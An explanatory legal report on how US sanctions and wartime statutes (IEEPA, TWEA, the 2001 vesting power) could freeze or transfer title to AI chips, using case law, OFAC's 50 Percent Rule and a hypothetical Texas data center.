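# US sanctions and trading-with-the-enemy powers to freeze or take title to AI hardware

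## Freezing, vesting and the hardware at issue

Two statutes give the President power over AI hardware in which foreigners have a stake. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main legal basis of modern American sanctions. It lets the President freeze foreign-linked property after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA), now almost entirely a wartime law, lets the government take foreign property outright. Both acts cover AI hardware because they apply to property in general, though neither has a special rule for computers.

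An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) designed for data centers. Because one chip is of little use for a large model, developers mount thousands of them in servers and connect the servers so that they share a single computation. They put this cluster in a data center, a building with the heavy electrical supply, cooling and network links that the machines need. This makes AI chips easier to find and keep in place than most things of similar value. A cluster sits in one known building, stops working when the power is cut, and can move only to another building with enough electricity to run it, whereas a bank balance can leave the country in seconds.

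A government might immobilize chips as a sanction, to deprive a hostile state or company of computing power. It might do so in a war, where the enemy's property is both a threat and a resource. Or it might do so because some owners refuse to hand over their chips under an international agreement to limit AI development, which requires each country to gather its chips at sites that inspectors can monitor. The law has to do something different in each case. A sanction succeeds if the owner can no longer use the chips. A government at war may want to use them itself, and the agreement requires someone to physically move them to the monitored sites.

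### Who holds title and who may use the chips

Blocking is the legal term for freezing. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most blocking orders, describes blocked property as frozen, "not seized". The owner keeps title but may not exercise the rights that normally come with it, and nobody else may deal in the property, without a license from OFAC. A general license covers everyone who meets its terms, while a specific license covers a particular applicant and transaction. A blocked person is a person or entity whose property Americans must freeze.

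Whoever holds the property carries out the freeze, so no marshal needs to seize it. An American landlord or data center operator holding a blocked person's servers must stop all dealings in them and report them to OFAC within 10 business days. The duty covers property inside the United States and property that Americans possess or control abroad. The owner may not run, sell or ship the blocked servers, and the government gains no right to run them either.

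Vesting is the transfer of title, by executive order, to a government agency or another person the President chooses. Under the vesting provisions in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), the recipient may hold, use, administer, liquidate or sell the property for the benefit of the United States. Those provisions do not require a court's approval first. The former owner loses both the title and the use of the chips, and can at best sue afterwards.

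Forfeiture also ends the owner's title, but it requires a court case in which the government ties the property to a violation of law. It doesn't require a war or an attack. The government has sometimes preferred forfeiture even where vesting looked available. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) found in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, that the government had apparently never vested Al Qaeda's assets in the United States and had pursued them through forfeiture. One of those cases was before a federal appeals court in 2015, with insurance companies trying to join it. AI chips would lose much more of their value than money over a period that long, because each new generation makes the last one less worth running.

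### From 1917 to 2001

Congress passed TWEA six months after entering the First World War. Casey and colleagues count it among 22 statutes from 1916 and 1917 that empowered the President to take control of private property for the war. The act defined an enemy more by residence and business than by citizenship, so a person of any nationality who lived or did business in enemy territory could qualify. Section 5(b), the most important provision for later history, at first covered only foreign exchange, gold and silver, and transfers of credit and securities. Other parts of the act dealt with enemy property, and by 1921 the Alien Property Custodian held so much of it that Congress kept TWEA in force while repealing other war powers.

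In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks, citing section 5(b), although the section applied only in wartime and the country was at peace. Three days later Congress approved his action and extended the section to any period of national emergency that the President declared. According to a Justice Department memorandum quoted in the House Committee on International Relations report *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), the bill was signed eight hours after it was introduced, and Congress voted on it before it was in print.

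On December 18, 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress added a vesting clause to section 5(b). The clause applied to the property of any foreign country or foreign national, whether or not the owner was an enemy. Because the section had also covered peacetime emergencies since 1933, its text on its face allowed a President, from 1941 until 1977, to take title to foreign property without a war by declaring an emergency. The Justice Department listed vesting among the section's emergency powers when the committee took up reform.

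Emergencies also tended not to end. President Truman declared one over Korea in 1950, and President Johnson relied on it in 1968 to restrict American companies' investment abroad. The House Committee on International Relations concluded that section 5(b) had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority".

Congress responded with Public Law 95-223 (1977), which divided the old power between two statutes. The first part of the law limited TWEA to wartime by removing the words about national emergencies from section 5(b). A transitional clause let the President continue existing programs against particular countries, such as the embargo of Cuba, by renewing them each year, but it does not authorize programs against new targets. The second part created IEEPA for emergencies short of war, which must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or substantially outside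 the United States.

Congress copied most of TWEA's regulatory powers into IEEPA but left out four. According to the House Committee on International Relations, these were the power to vest foreign property, "i.e., to take title" to it, and the powers to regulate purely domestic transactions, to regulate gold or bullion, and to seize records. The first omission matters most for AI hardware. Because Congress chose to leave out the vesting power, it is hard for a President to argue that the power to freeze chips includes the power to take title to them.

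*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes that argument even harder to sustain. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The majority reasoned that each of the nine verbs in the act's main grant of power authorizes a distinct action, and that Congress would have named tariffs if it had meant to include them. "Vest" and "confiscate" are not among the nine verbs either, though the case was not about confiscation.

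After the September 11 attacks, Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress that the government needed "the capacity for more than a freeze". In October 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which added a separate paragraph to IEEPA giving the President a limited authority to confiscate and vest property (the 2001 power). The President can use it only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only against those the President finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. As of January 2024, Casey and colleagues could apparently identify only one occasion for its use, in 2003, when President George W. Bush vested Iraqi government funds in the Treasury.

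### Which power is available when

The law since 2001 comes down to three situations. Each row of the table assumes property within the jurisdiction of the United States.

| Situation | Power available | Whose property it reaches | Does title pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Blocking under IEEPA | Property in which any foreign country or foreign national has any interest | No |
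| Armed hostilities, or an attack by foreigners | The 2001 power, in addition to blocking | Property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that the President determines planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attack | Yes |
| Declared war | Vesting under TWEA section 5(b), in addition to blocking | Property or interests of any foreign country or foreign national | Yes |

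The power in the first row is by far the easiest to invoke. In their September 2025 update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 national emergencies declared under IEEPA since 1977, with 46 still in force. A President who wants to freeze chips will have little trouble declaring an emergency, and an existing one may already fit the threat. But an emergency alone allows only a freeze. Because the 2001 power is part of IEEPA, it requires an emergency too, along with hostilities or an attack.

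As the third column shows, blocking covers property *in which* a foreigner has any interest, so a foreign minority stake or a lender's claim might be enough to allow a freeze. The two vesting powers apply to property or interests *of* a foreigner. If Americans and foreigners both have claims on the same machines, the government could therefore freeze them but would struggle to take full title.

The word "war" is also open to some interpretation, because section 5(b) in the U.S. Code applies "During the time of war", without the word "declared". But the House Committee on International Relations described the 1977 change as keeping these powers for a war declared by Congress, and the House Judiciary Committee read TWEA the same way in 2001. A President who relied on TWEA in an undeclared war would have to argue against both committee reports.

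### The example data center

The rules are easier to test on a concrete case. The example data center is hypothetical, and its facts are these:

- It is in Texas, has 100 megawatts of power, and holds 50,000 AI chips. Each chip cost $50,000 together with its share of the server around it, so the hardware cost $2.5 billion in all.
- The company that owns the chips does not own the building. It leases the space from an American landlord at $150 per kilowatt a month, which comes to $15 million a month.
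- A foreign sovereign fund (an investment fund that belongs to a foreign state) holds 45% of the company. A second foreign investor holds 10%, and a US pension fund holds the other 45%.
- A foreign bank has lent the company $1.5 billion, with the chips as security. If the company defaults, the bank can claim them.

The chip price is a round-number assumption; actual prices depend on the model and the size of the order. Halving or doubling it would change the sums at stake but not the legal conclusions. The power figure is based on 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the networking.

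The rent is easier to check. The real estate firm JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) put the average for leases above 20 megawatts at $129 per kilowatt a month in mid-2025. Citing later JLL figures, the law firm Mintz (2026) reported that rents for leases of 1 megawatt and more rose by an average of 13% over 2025. Even if all of that rise came after the middle of the year, it would only bring $129 to about $146. But CBRE, another real estate firm, found that asking rents rose again for every major size of lease in the first half of 2026, so $150 is a fair figure for a large tenant. CBRE reported a higher figure of $195.94 for the end of 2025, but that was for leases of 250 to 500 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of the size of this one.

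The landlord has a large investment that depends on the tenant's rent. CBRE estimated in mid-2026 that the most demanding data centers cost $14 million to $16 million per megawatt to build, so a building like this one could cost around $1.5 billion, as much as the bank has lent. The rent is $180 million a year. A freeze on the tenant would put that income in doubt while the tenant's servers still occupied the space.

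It would also be hard to move the chips somewhere else nearby. CBRE counted 1,432.8 megawatts of data center capacity in the Dallas-Fort Worth market in the first half of 2026, but only 39.6 megawatts were available. The example data center needs two and a half times the available amount. An order to move the machines would probably mean splitting up the cluster, sending it to another region or storing it.

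The facility looks more foreign when measured by money at stake than by shareholding. No foreign shareholder has half of the company, though the two together have 55%. Suppose the chips are the company's only significant asset and are still worth the $2.5 billion they cost. After the $1.5 billion loan, $1 billion is left for the shareholders: $450 million for the sovereign fund, $100 million for the second foreign investor and $450 million for the pension fund. Counting the bank, foreigners then have $2.05 billion at stake in the hardware, or 82% of its value. The American pension fund has the remaining 18%, and a freeze on the chips would tie up its money too.

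## Deciding whether a foreign interest reaches the chips

IEEPA lets the President freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, but Presidents normally issue orders that freeze only the property of particular governments, companies or people. A cluster of AI chips with foreign investors can therefore be well within the President's power to freeze without being covered by any order in force.

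The statute covers "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", as long as the property is subject to American jurisdiction. When President George H. W. Bush froze Iraqi assets in August 1990, his order covered the Government of Iraq and its "agencies, instrumentalities and controlled entities". President George W. Bush's order after the September 11 attacks started with a list of 27 terrorists, terrorist organizations and supporters. It also let the Treasury add anyone who supported those on the list, acted for them, or was "owned or controlled by" them, according to Olson, Keisler and colleagues in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, the government's filing asking the Supreme Court not to hear a frozen charity's appeal. So officials have to check both that a foreign party has some interest in the chips and that the order blocks that party.

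OFAC defines "interest" and "property" very broadly. *General Definitions* (2013), from OFAC's Liberia sanctions regulations, defines an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Its definition of property is a long list that includes goods, leaseholds, liens, services, contracts and interests that are "present, future or contingent". OFAC uses the same wording in other programs, and CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, carried the same list in February 2026. Servers are goods, but computing time is not on the list and would have to count as a service or a contract to qualify as property.

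### How far "any interest" stretches

Two American charities litigated the meaning of the phrase after September 11, and both lost. Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois corporation, argued that an American corporation is an American citizen and owns all of its own property, so no foreigner can have an interest in it. In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. Paul H. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Easterbrook agreed that foreign directors and shareholders do not change a corporation's citizenship. But he held that an interest under IEEPA depends on who benefits from the property, not on who holds legal title. Otherwise, in his example, Osama bin Laden could have protected his money by putting it in an Illinois trust with an American bank as trustee. Courts should look at "how assets could be controlled and used". Global Relief spent its money abroad for the benefit of non-citizens, so its assets fell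 within the statute.

In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. John D. Ashcroft* (2003), Judge Sentelle held for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that the government may freeze property even if a foreigner's interest in it is not legally enforceable. OFAC had blocked all the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a California corporation based in Texas, in December 2001 over its links to Hamas. The foundation argued that the foreign interest had to be "legally enforceable", but Sentelle read Congress's phrase "any interest" as putting no limit on the kind of interest. He found it enough that the foundation raised money for Hamas in the United States and that Hamas officials had given it funds.

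A foreign state therefore cannot protect its chips by holding a data center through a Delaware company or a trust, because it still has an interest in the machines. But Easterbrook added that a foreign beneficial interest "does not automatically" expose property to a freeze, which matters to anyone with ordinary foreign investors. The government must still show that the owner meets the terms of the order. In Global Relief's case, it needed evidence that the group supported terrorism.

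The closest precedent for AI hardware involves several furnaces that Consarc, a New Jersey manufacturer, agreed to sell to an Iraqi ministry in May 1989. The ministry said it would use them to make artificial limbs. Shortly before shipment, the Defense Department warned that Iraq wanted them for its nuclear weapons program, and the Commerce Department revoked the export licenses. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait and the President froze Iraqi property. By then Iraq had paid $1.1 million down, and an Iraqi bank had pledged $6.4 million in a New York account to cover the payment to Consarc once it produced shipping documents. Consarc still had the furnaces and sold one to a Japanese company for $1.7 million.

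Consarc sued for the $6.4 million and won in the trial court, but Judge Sentelle (1994) reversed in *Consarc Corporation, et al. v. Iraqi Ministry, et al*. The pledged money would go back to the Iraqi side if Consarc did not ship by February 1, 1991, so Iraq had a contingent interest in the money on the day of the freeze, and that was enough to freeze it. A year later, Judge Sentelle (1995) held in *Consarc Corp. v. U.S. Treasury Dep't, Office of Foreign Assets Control* that Iraq still had "some interest" in the goods Consarc had made for it, although Iraq had never held title to them. OFAC could freeze the unsold furnace and the proceeds of the one already sold until Consarc put Iraq's down payment into a blocked account.

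A server maker could easily end up in Consarc's position. Suppose it has built a $500 million cluster for a foreign buyer and taken a 20% deposit, and an order blocks the buyer while the machines are still in the maker's warehouse. If OFAC applied the rule it used for Iraq, the maker would have to put the $100 million deposit into a blocked account before selling the cluster to somebody else.

A case about another Iraqi purchase shows a limit on what counts as a foreign interest. Centrifugal Casting Machine, an American company, had drawn a $2.7 million down payment for pipe-making equipment under a letter of credit, which is a bank's own promise to pay a seller. The government argued that Iraq had an interest in this money because Iraq could claim it back for breach of contract. Judge Seymour (1992) rejected that argument in *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co., Inc. v. American Bank & Trust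 Co* because the payment had come from the bank, and an unfiled lawsuit gives the possible plaintiff no property interest in the other side's assets. By the same logic, a foreign customer's grievance against an American data center company does not give the customer an interest in the company's chips.

These decisions are not fully consistent, because Seymour required an interest that ordinary law would recognize and Sentelle, a decade later, did not. Neither court's decisions are binding in Texas, where the example data center is located. Both Consarc opinions also relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, which weakens the furnace decisions more than the charity ones, which rest mainly on IEEPA's words and purpose. The government could still rely on the provision of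 IEEPA that expressly lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions".

### Adding up the owners

When an order blocks an investor, the investor's company may be blocked too. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), which replaced a 2008 version, provided for adding the stakes of several blocked persons together. OFAC's FAQ page *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* explains that the stakes count together even if OFAC blocked the investors under different sanctions programs. The company can be blocked without being named on any list, so its American landlord has to find out who owns it and add up the blocked persons' stakes.

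Take the company in the example to be a Delaware corporation. The results are then as follows.

| Whom the order blocks | Blocked share of the company | Is the company blocked automatically? | What Americans must freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sovereign fund and the second investor | 55% | Yes | All of the company's property, including the chips |
| The sovereign fund only | 45% | No | The fund's shares and any payments due to it |
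| The second investor only | 10% | No | The second investor's shares and any payments due to it |
| The sovereign fund only, but the fund owns half of the second investor | 55% | Yes | All of the company's property, including the chips |

If the order blocks only the fund, and the fund has no stake in the second investor, the chips can probably keep running. The company must pay the fund's dividends into a blocked account at an American financial institution, and OFAC says a company in this position "may be able to continue operating", depending on what property it has to block. So the status of $2.5 billion of hardware can depend on a 10% shareholding worth $100 million.

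The last row of the table involves a chain of ownership. At each step in the chain, OFAC checks whether blocked persons own at least half of the company. If they do, it counts all of that company's holdings as theirs, rather than multiplying percentages along the chain. If a blocked person owns 50% of a parent company that owns 50% of a subsidiary, OFAC treats the subsidiary as blocked, even though the person's economic stake in it is only 25%. A blocked person who owns 25% of each of two parent companies, each with half of the subsidiary, has the same 25% stake, but the subsidiary is not blocked. A well-advised owner could therefore choose the second structure to avoid blocking.

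Control alone also doesn't trigger the rule. A blocked person who owns 30% of a company can run it without bringing it under the rule, although Americans may not sign a contract with that person, even if he or she signs for the company. The rule limits only automatic blocking. OFAC can still list a controlled company by name, and a sovereign fund's 45% stake should easily count as "any interest" under the statute.

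Some orders don't depend on the 50% line. An order that blocks a foreign government together with the entities it controls, as the Iraq order did, might cover the example company even at 45%. The sovereign fund and the American pension fund have equal stakes, so the second investor decides any vote where they disagree. If that investor reliably votes with the sovereign fund, the foreign state has control in practice.

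### Selling down below half

The two foreign investors' combined stake is just over the ownership threshold. If they sold a little more than 5% of the company, worth about $50 million, before an order blocked them, the automatic rule would not cover the company or any of its chips. If they sell afterwards, the chips in Texas stay frozen, because OFAC does not recognize an unlicensed transfer of an interest in property that is already blocked in the United States. The owners would then need a license, or OFAC would have to take one of them off its list.

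In April 2018 OFAC imposed sanctions on three companies in which Oleg Deripaska, a Russian businessman under sanctions, had large stakes: the energy company En+, the aluminum producer Rusal and the power producer EuroSibEnergo. That December the U.S. Treasury (2018) told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on the companies in 30 days, because they had agreed to reduce his holdings to below 50% and change their boards. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2018), his share of En+ would fall from about 70% to 44.95%, and he could vote no more than 35% of its shares. He would get no cash for the shares he gave up, or from future dividends. En+ Group added that its own board and Rusal's each had to have a majority of independent directors. The sanctions on the companies ended on January 27, 2019, but Deripaska remained under sanctions.

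Deripaska ended up with almost the same share as the sovereign fund in the example. But OFAC had listed his companies by name, so getting below half was not enough, and OFAC could insist on who sat on the boards and who cast the votes. It is doubtful that this removed foreign influence. Some of the shares went to VTB, a Russian bank, and BOFIT (2019), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, thought the sale had little effect on the companies' ties to the Russian government. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* reported that independent third parties would cast VTB's new votes and the rest of Deripaska's. It also noted that En+'s stake in Rusal rose to an outright majority because the commodity trader Glencore swapped its Rusal shares for En+ shares.

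A settlement like this would allow frozen chips to be used again while the blocked owner kept nearly half of the company. That may be acceptable if the purpose was to punish the owner. It would be a poor result if the government wanted to keep the computing power from a rival state, unless the terms also restricted who could use the chips.

OFAC has since become more suspicious of sales by blocked persons. In March 2026 it published guidance on "sham transactions", in which a blocked person hides a continuing interest in property. Its warning signs include a price that makes no commercial sense, a buyer who is a relative or close associate, and a sale close to the date of the sanctions. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the 50 Percent Rule, because OFAC now seems to look at control and benefit as well as ownership. The firm cites enforcement cases between 2022 and 2025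 over an American trust. OFAC treated the trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even though that person owned less than half, and penalized people who had relied on legal advice based on the published rule.

The complaint is fair, although a firm that advises companies on sanctions will naturally prefer a bright line. OFAC still says in its answers that the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". In the example, selling 6% to an unrelated American buyer at a market price should still work, but selling it to the fund's former managers a week before the order probably would not.

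### Lenders, tenants, small shareholders and customers

A foreigner can have an interest in a machine without owning any part of the company that has it. OFAC's definitions do not mention data centers, so whether a foreigner has an interest in a data center's chips depends on the definitions' general wording and the case law.

If an order blocks the foreign bank in the example, the bank's security interest in the chips is also property, because OFAC's definition of property includes "liens or other rights in the nature of security". The bank can take the chips only if the company defaults, but Sentelle held in the first Consarc case that a contingent interest is enough. The President's power to freeze the chips on this ground is about as clear as anything in this area.

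The company would need a license to sell the chips or hand them over to the bank, but whether it would need one to run them is arguable. OFAC's rules define blocked property to include property in which a blocked person "has an interest", and they forbid "other dealings" in that property without permission. Read literally, this covers every chip under the lien. The company would argue that training a model is not a dealing in the bank's collateral, and that a blocked minority shareholder doesn't stop a company from operating either. The comparison is weak because a shareholder's interest is in the shares, while the bank's is in the chips themselves. The government may therefore have a stronger basis for restricting the chips when a blocked lender has a lien on them, even if it owns no shares, than when a blocked shareholder owns 45% of the company.

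OFAC's list of property interests also includes leaseholds. Suppose an American company leases an entire cluster to a foreign tenant, and an order then blocks the tenant. It is settled that the company can no longer let the tenant use the machines. It will want to end the lease and find another tenant, but it may not be free to. Under the Iraqi regulations, as Sentelle applied them, a court judgment that took away Iraq's interest in the bank account was itself a forbidden transfer. The same reasoning suggests that the American company would need a license to cancel the tenant's rights. Until it got one, the cluster would sit idle and earn no rent.

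The statute seems most alarming when applied to listed companies, because foreigners own at least a few shares in practically every large American one. If "any interest" includes a 2% shareholding, a President who declared an emergency could freeze the chips of nearly any American technology company. The statute's wording allows this, as does Sentelle's view that Congress set no limit.

The arguments on the other side are better. The charity cases concerned organizations that the government had linked to terrorism. Easterbrook asked who could control and use the assets, and a passive shareholder with 2% can do neither. Judge Cudahy, who agreed with the result in Global Relief's case, warned that the concept of an interest "may in some cases be tenuous". Congress left purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA, and that limit would mean very little if a few foreign shareholders could make a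 company's whole business foreign. Under ordinary sanctions practice, an order blocking the 2% shareholder freezes the shares and dividends, and the company keeps operating.

The hardest case is rented computing time, where an American company owns the chips and a foreign customer uses them over the internet. If an order blocks the customer, the company must cut it off, because OFAC counts both services and contracts as property. But the order does not necessarily freeze the chips. A customer who pays by the hour for whatever chips are available has no claim on any particular machine, so the company can close the account and rent the same chips to someone else.

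A customer who has reserved 20,000 identified chips for three years is much closer to a tenant. Easterbrook's reasoning would help the government, since that customer decides what the chips compute and gets all the benefit. Seymour's would help the company, which could argue that the customer has only a contract claim. The company would probably win on hourly rentals, but a court could go either way on long, exclusive ones.

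### Finding the foreign interests

Officials can apply these tests only if they know who the investors, lenders and customers are. A data center's landlord knows its tenant, but may not know who owns the tenant's second-largest shareholder. IEEPA's main grant of power begins with the word "investigate", and since 2001 it has also allowed a freeze during an investigation. According to Olson and colleagues, OFAC froze Global Relief's assets in this way on December 14, 2001, the day the FBI searched its headquarters. OFAC did not make its final designation until October 2002. A mistaken ten-month freeze would be expensive for an owner of AI chips, even if OFAC then lifted it.

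In June 1941, when President Roosevelt extended the freeze on European assets, he also ordered a census of all foreign-owned property in the United States, which the Treasury carried out. The regulations required a report on form TFR-300 for property in which any foreign country or national had an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", the same words that OFAC uses today. Reports had to cover holdings on both June 1, 1940 and June 14, 1941, which would have helped officials see what had changed hands as the war spread.

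TIME reported that the census covered any asset worth more than $1,000, from stocks and bank accounts to antique furniture and "several head of cattle". It also covered patents and safe-deposit boxes of any value. Anyone who failed to file risked a $10,000 fine or ten years in jail. The magazine doubted that the census would be complete, because the order exempted foreigners who had lived only in the United States since June 1940 or earlier, including some of the wealthiest owners, who had brought their assets over ahead of the war. It was also unclear how the Treasury would find people who didn't file.

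The Treasury's records outlasted their original purpose. According to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, the Treasury took another census in 1948, of assets that were still blocked, and the forms went to the Justice Department's Office of Alien Property. Owners of AI hardware might reasonably worry about having to complete a modern version, because a register made for a freeze would be just as useful for taking title later.

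A census of AI chips would be easier in one respect than the Treasury's 1941 census, which had to reach every warehouse keeper and every refugee with a bank account. Large clusters are much easier to locate, so officials could start by having data center operators name their tenants, who could then report their shareholders, lenders and largest customers. Tracing the shareholders would take the longest, because the owners with the most to lose have the most reason to use trusts and layers of companies. Under the 50 Percent Rule, a 49% stake in one of those layers can be enough to keep the chips out of an automatic freeze.

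## Declaring the emergency and writing the blocking order

Once officials know who has a stake in a cluster, the President can freeze it with a single document. President Trump used the same form for Executive Order 13873, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2019). In it, he found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weak points in communications technology, and he cited IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and a statute that lets Presidents delegate their powers. Nobody has to approve such an order beforehand, and the legal limits apply mostly to its wording.

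### From the finding to the yearly renewal

The President must first find that there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, as IEEPA requires. The threat has to come from abroad, but the property doesn't, so an order can cover chips in Texas. If the sovereign fund's government were using the example data center to design weapons, the finding would be easy to write. It would be much harder if the danger came from an American company recklessly training a model with some foreign money. The President would have property to freeze because of the foreign money, but the threat would come from inside the United States.

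The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs the declaration. According to Casey and colleagues, the President must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. Under the act's text on govinfo, the President must also specify which provisions of law the government will use before it can use any emergency powers. A later order can add a provision that the first one omitted.

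IEEPA also requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before acting. The President must then immediately send Congress a report explaining the circumstances, why they amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat, which powers the government will use and why it needs them, and which countries it is acting against. Further reports are due every six months.

The President usually delegates sanctions powers to the Treasury, which acts through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The powers under the 2019 technology emergency went mainly to the Commerce Department. Either department could run a freeze on chips. OFAC has the rules and staff for frozen property, while Commerce knows the hardware because it administers export controls on chips. Putting the Treasury in charge and requiring it to consult Commerce would probably work best.

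The penalties are heavy enough to make landlords and banks cooperate. Casey and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlicensed sale of the example cluster for $2.5 billion could bring a $5 billion fine. A criminal conviction can bring 20 years in prison.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Renewal takes little effort. In May 2020, for example, a White House notice repeated the finding behind the technology emergency and continued the emergency "for 1 year". The House committee that drafted IEEPA described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief", but Casey and colleagues found that those invoking IEEPA often last nearly a decade. An owner whose chips are frozen that long may find them hardly worth using when they are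 returned.

In theory, Congress can end an emergency earlier. The act's text on govinfo requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes fast-track procedures that should let a simple majority bring the question to a final vote. But since 1985 the resolution has needed the President's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto, and a President who has just frozen the chips will probably veto it. Until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency.

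### Using the powers only against the declared threat

IEEPA allows the President to use these powers only to deal with the threat identified in the declaration. A new threat requires a new declaration. This matters for AI hardware because a government may have several reasons to want a cluster out of foreign hands. For example, an emergency declared over a foreign state's cyberattacks would not justify freezing its chips to shield American cloud companies from competition or to free up electricity.

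Courts have not settled how directly the measure must address the threat. In May 2025 the U.S. Court of International Trade held that tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China did not "deal with" drug trafficking, because they put pressure on the three governments but did nothing to stop the drugs themselves. Under that reasoning, courts could strike down any sanction meant as leverage. However, the Supreme Court later decided the tariff case on other grounds. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned Iranian assets frozen during the hostage crisis, it had also accepted that a President may hold such assets as a "bargaining chip". A President could therefore probably freeze a foreign state's AI hardware to pressure that state to negotiate, as long as the negotiations were about the declared threat.

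### What the order can command

The main grant of power combines nine verbs with a long list of acts involving foreign-linked property. The table gives an example of how each verb could apply to a chip.

| Verb in the statute | A possible order |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Report who owns, finances and rents each server |
| Block during an investigation | Leave the cluster untouched while OFAC traces its owners |
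| Regulate | Run the chips only for approved customers, and keep logs |
| Direct and compel | Disconnect the owner's remote access |
| Nullify, void | Treat last week's sale of the cluster as having no effect |
| Prevent, prohibit | Do not run, sell or ship the chips |

The word "block" covers only a freeze during an investigation. Ordinary freezes have no fixed end and have always rested on other verbs, chiefly "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit".

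Of the acts listed, "use" is the most important for computing. Freezing a bank account works by stopping transfers, but a chip is valuable to its owner while it runs, even if it never changes hands. "Holding" and "withholding" apply to anyone who has the chips or refuses to give them up. "Transfer" covers a sale or the foreign bank taking its collateral. "Transportation" and "exportation" cover moving the chips by truck or ship. The list also includes "exercising any right, power, or privilege", which would cover the sovereign fund's votes at a shareholders' meeting and its contractual right to log in to the servers.

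Some combinations do much more than freeze property in place. The President could compel "transportation" by ordering a data center operator to move machines to another site. There is only a weak argument that the government could compel "use" by making the operator run the chips for federal agencies, because the 2001 power expressly allows the government to use property after confiscating it, and Congress put no such words in the freezing power. It is also doubtful that a compelled "transfer" could permanently end the owner's title.

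### What the tariff ruling means for chips

*Learning Resources* is the Supreme Court's most important decision on these verbs. In 2025 President Trump relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" to impose tariffs on nearly all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that "two words separated by 16 others" could not support a power to tax.

Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons why the power to "regulate" in IEEPA does not include a power to tax. In ordinary usage, to regulate is to control something by rule, and when Congress wants to let an official tax, it grants that power separately. None of the eight other verbs in the list authorizes raising revenue, and they would be "wasted ink" if "regulate" were as broad as the government claimed. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part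 of the act unconstitutional.

The government reasonably replied that because IEEPA lets the President ban imports altogether, it seems odd that he may not take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers. The law firm Paul, Weiss highlighted this passage in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

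The six justices in the majority split evenly over method. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials must point to clear authorization from Congress before they use a power of extraordinary economic or political importance. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented because they considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that only the parts of Roberts's opinion with six votes are binding, which excludes the part on major questions.

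The opinions in the case support an ordinary freeze. The majority described the other eight verbs as covering what a President might do "in sanctioning foreign actors", and Jackson concluded from the committee reports that Congress meant to delegate a power to "freeze and control foreign property transactions". A freeze on a hostile state's chips closely fits both descriptions.

Charging for an exemption from the freeze would be much riskier. Suppose OFAC let the example company keep running its chips if it paid 15% of its revenue to the Treasury. The fee would raise money for the government, and the statute gives no power to do that. The government might argue that because it can shut the chips down completely, it can also accept money to leave them on, but the Court rejected nearly the same argument about tariffs.

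A freeze on every AI chip in the country whose owner has any foreign shareholder would also be vulnerable in court. The phrase "any interest" might cover it, but Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably want clearer statutory language before accepting a power over much of the American technology industry. If the three dissenters supported the government, it would still need two more votes. Gorsuch did write that the major questions doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional authority of his own, as he sometimes does in foreign affairs. That could help the government defend a freeze on a foreign state's cluster, but it would hardly help with an American company that has a few passive investors abroad.

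Early signs suggest that lower courts will confine the ruling to taxes. In August 2026 the Court of International Trade upheld President Trump's use of IEEPA to end the tariff exemption for packages worth $800 or less. JURIST's *US trade court rules Trump may eliminate tariff exemption for low-cost imports* (2026) quoted the words at issue, which let the President "nullify" or "void" the exercise of a "privilege". According to the law firm Troutman's *The $800 Free Pass Is Gone* (2026), the court reasoned that ending the exemption created no new duty and only applied rates Congress had already authorized. The same words could let a President cancel a foreign investor's option to buy more chips, or its right to appoint a data center's directors.

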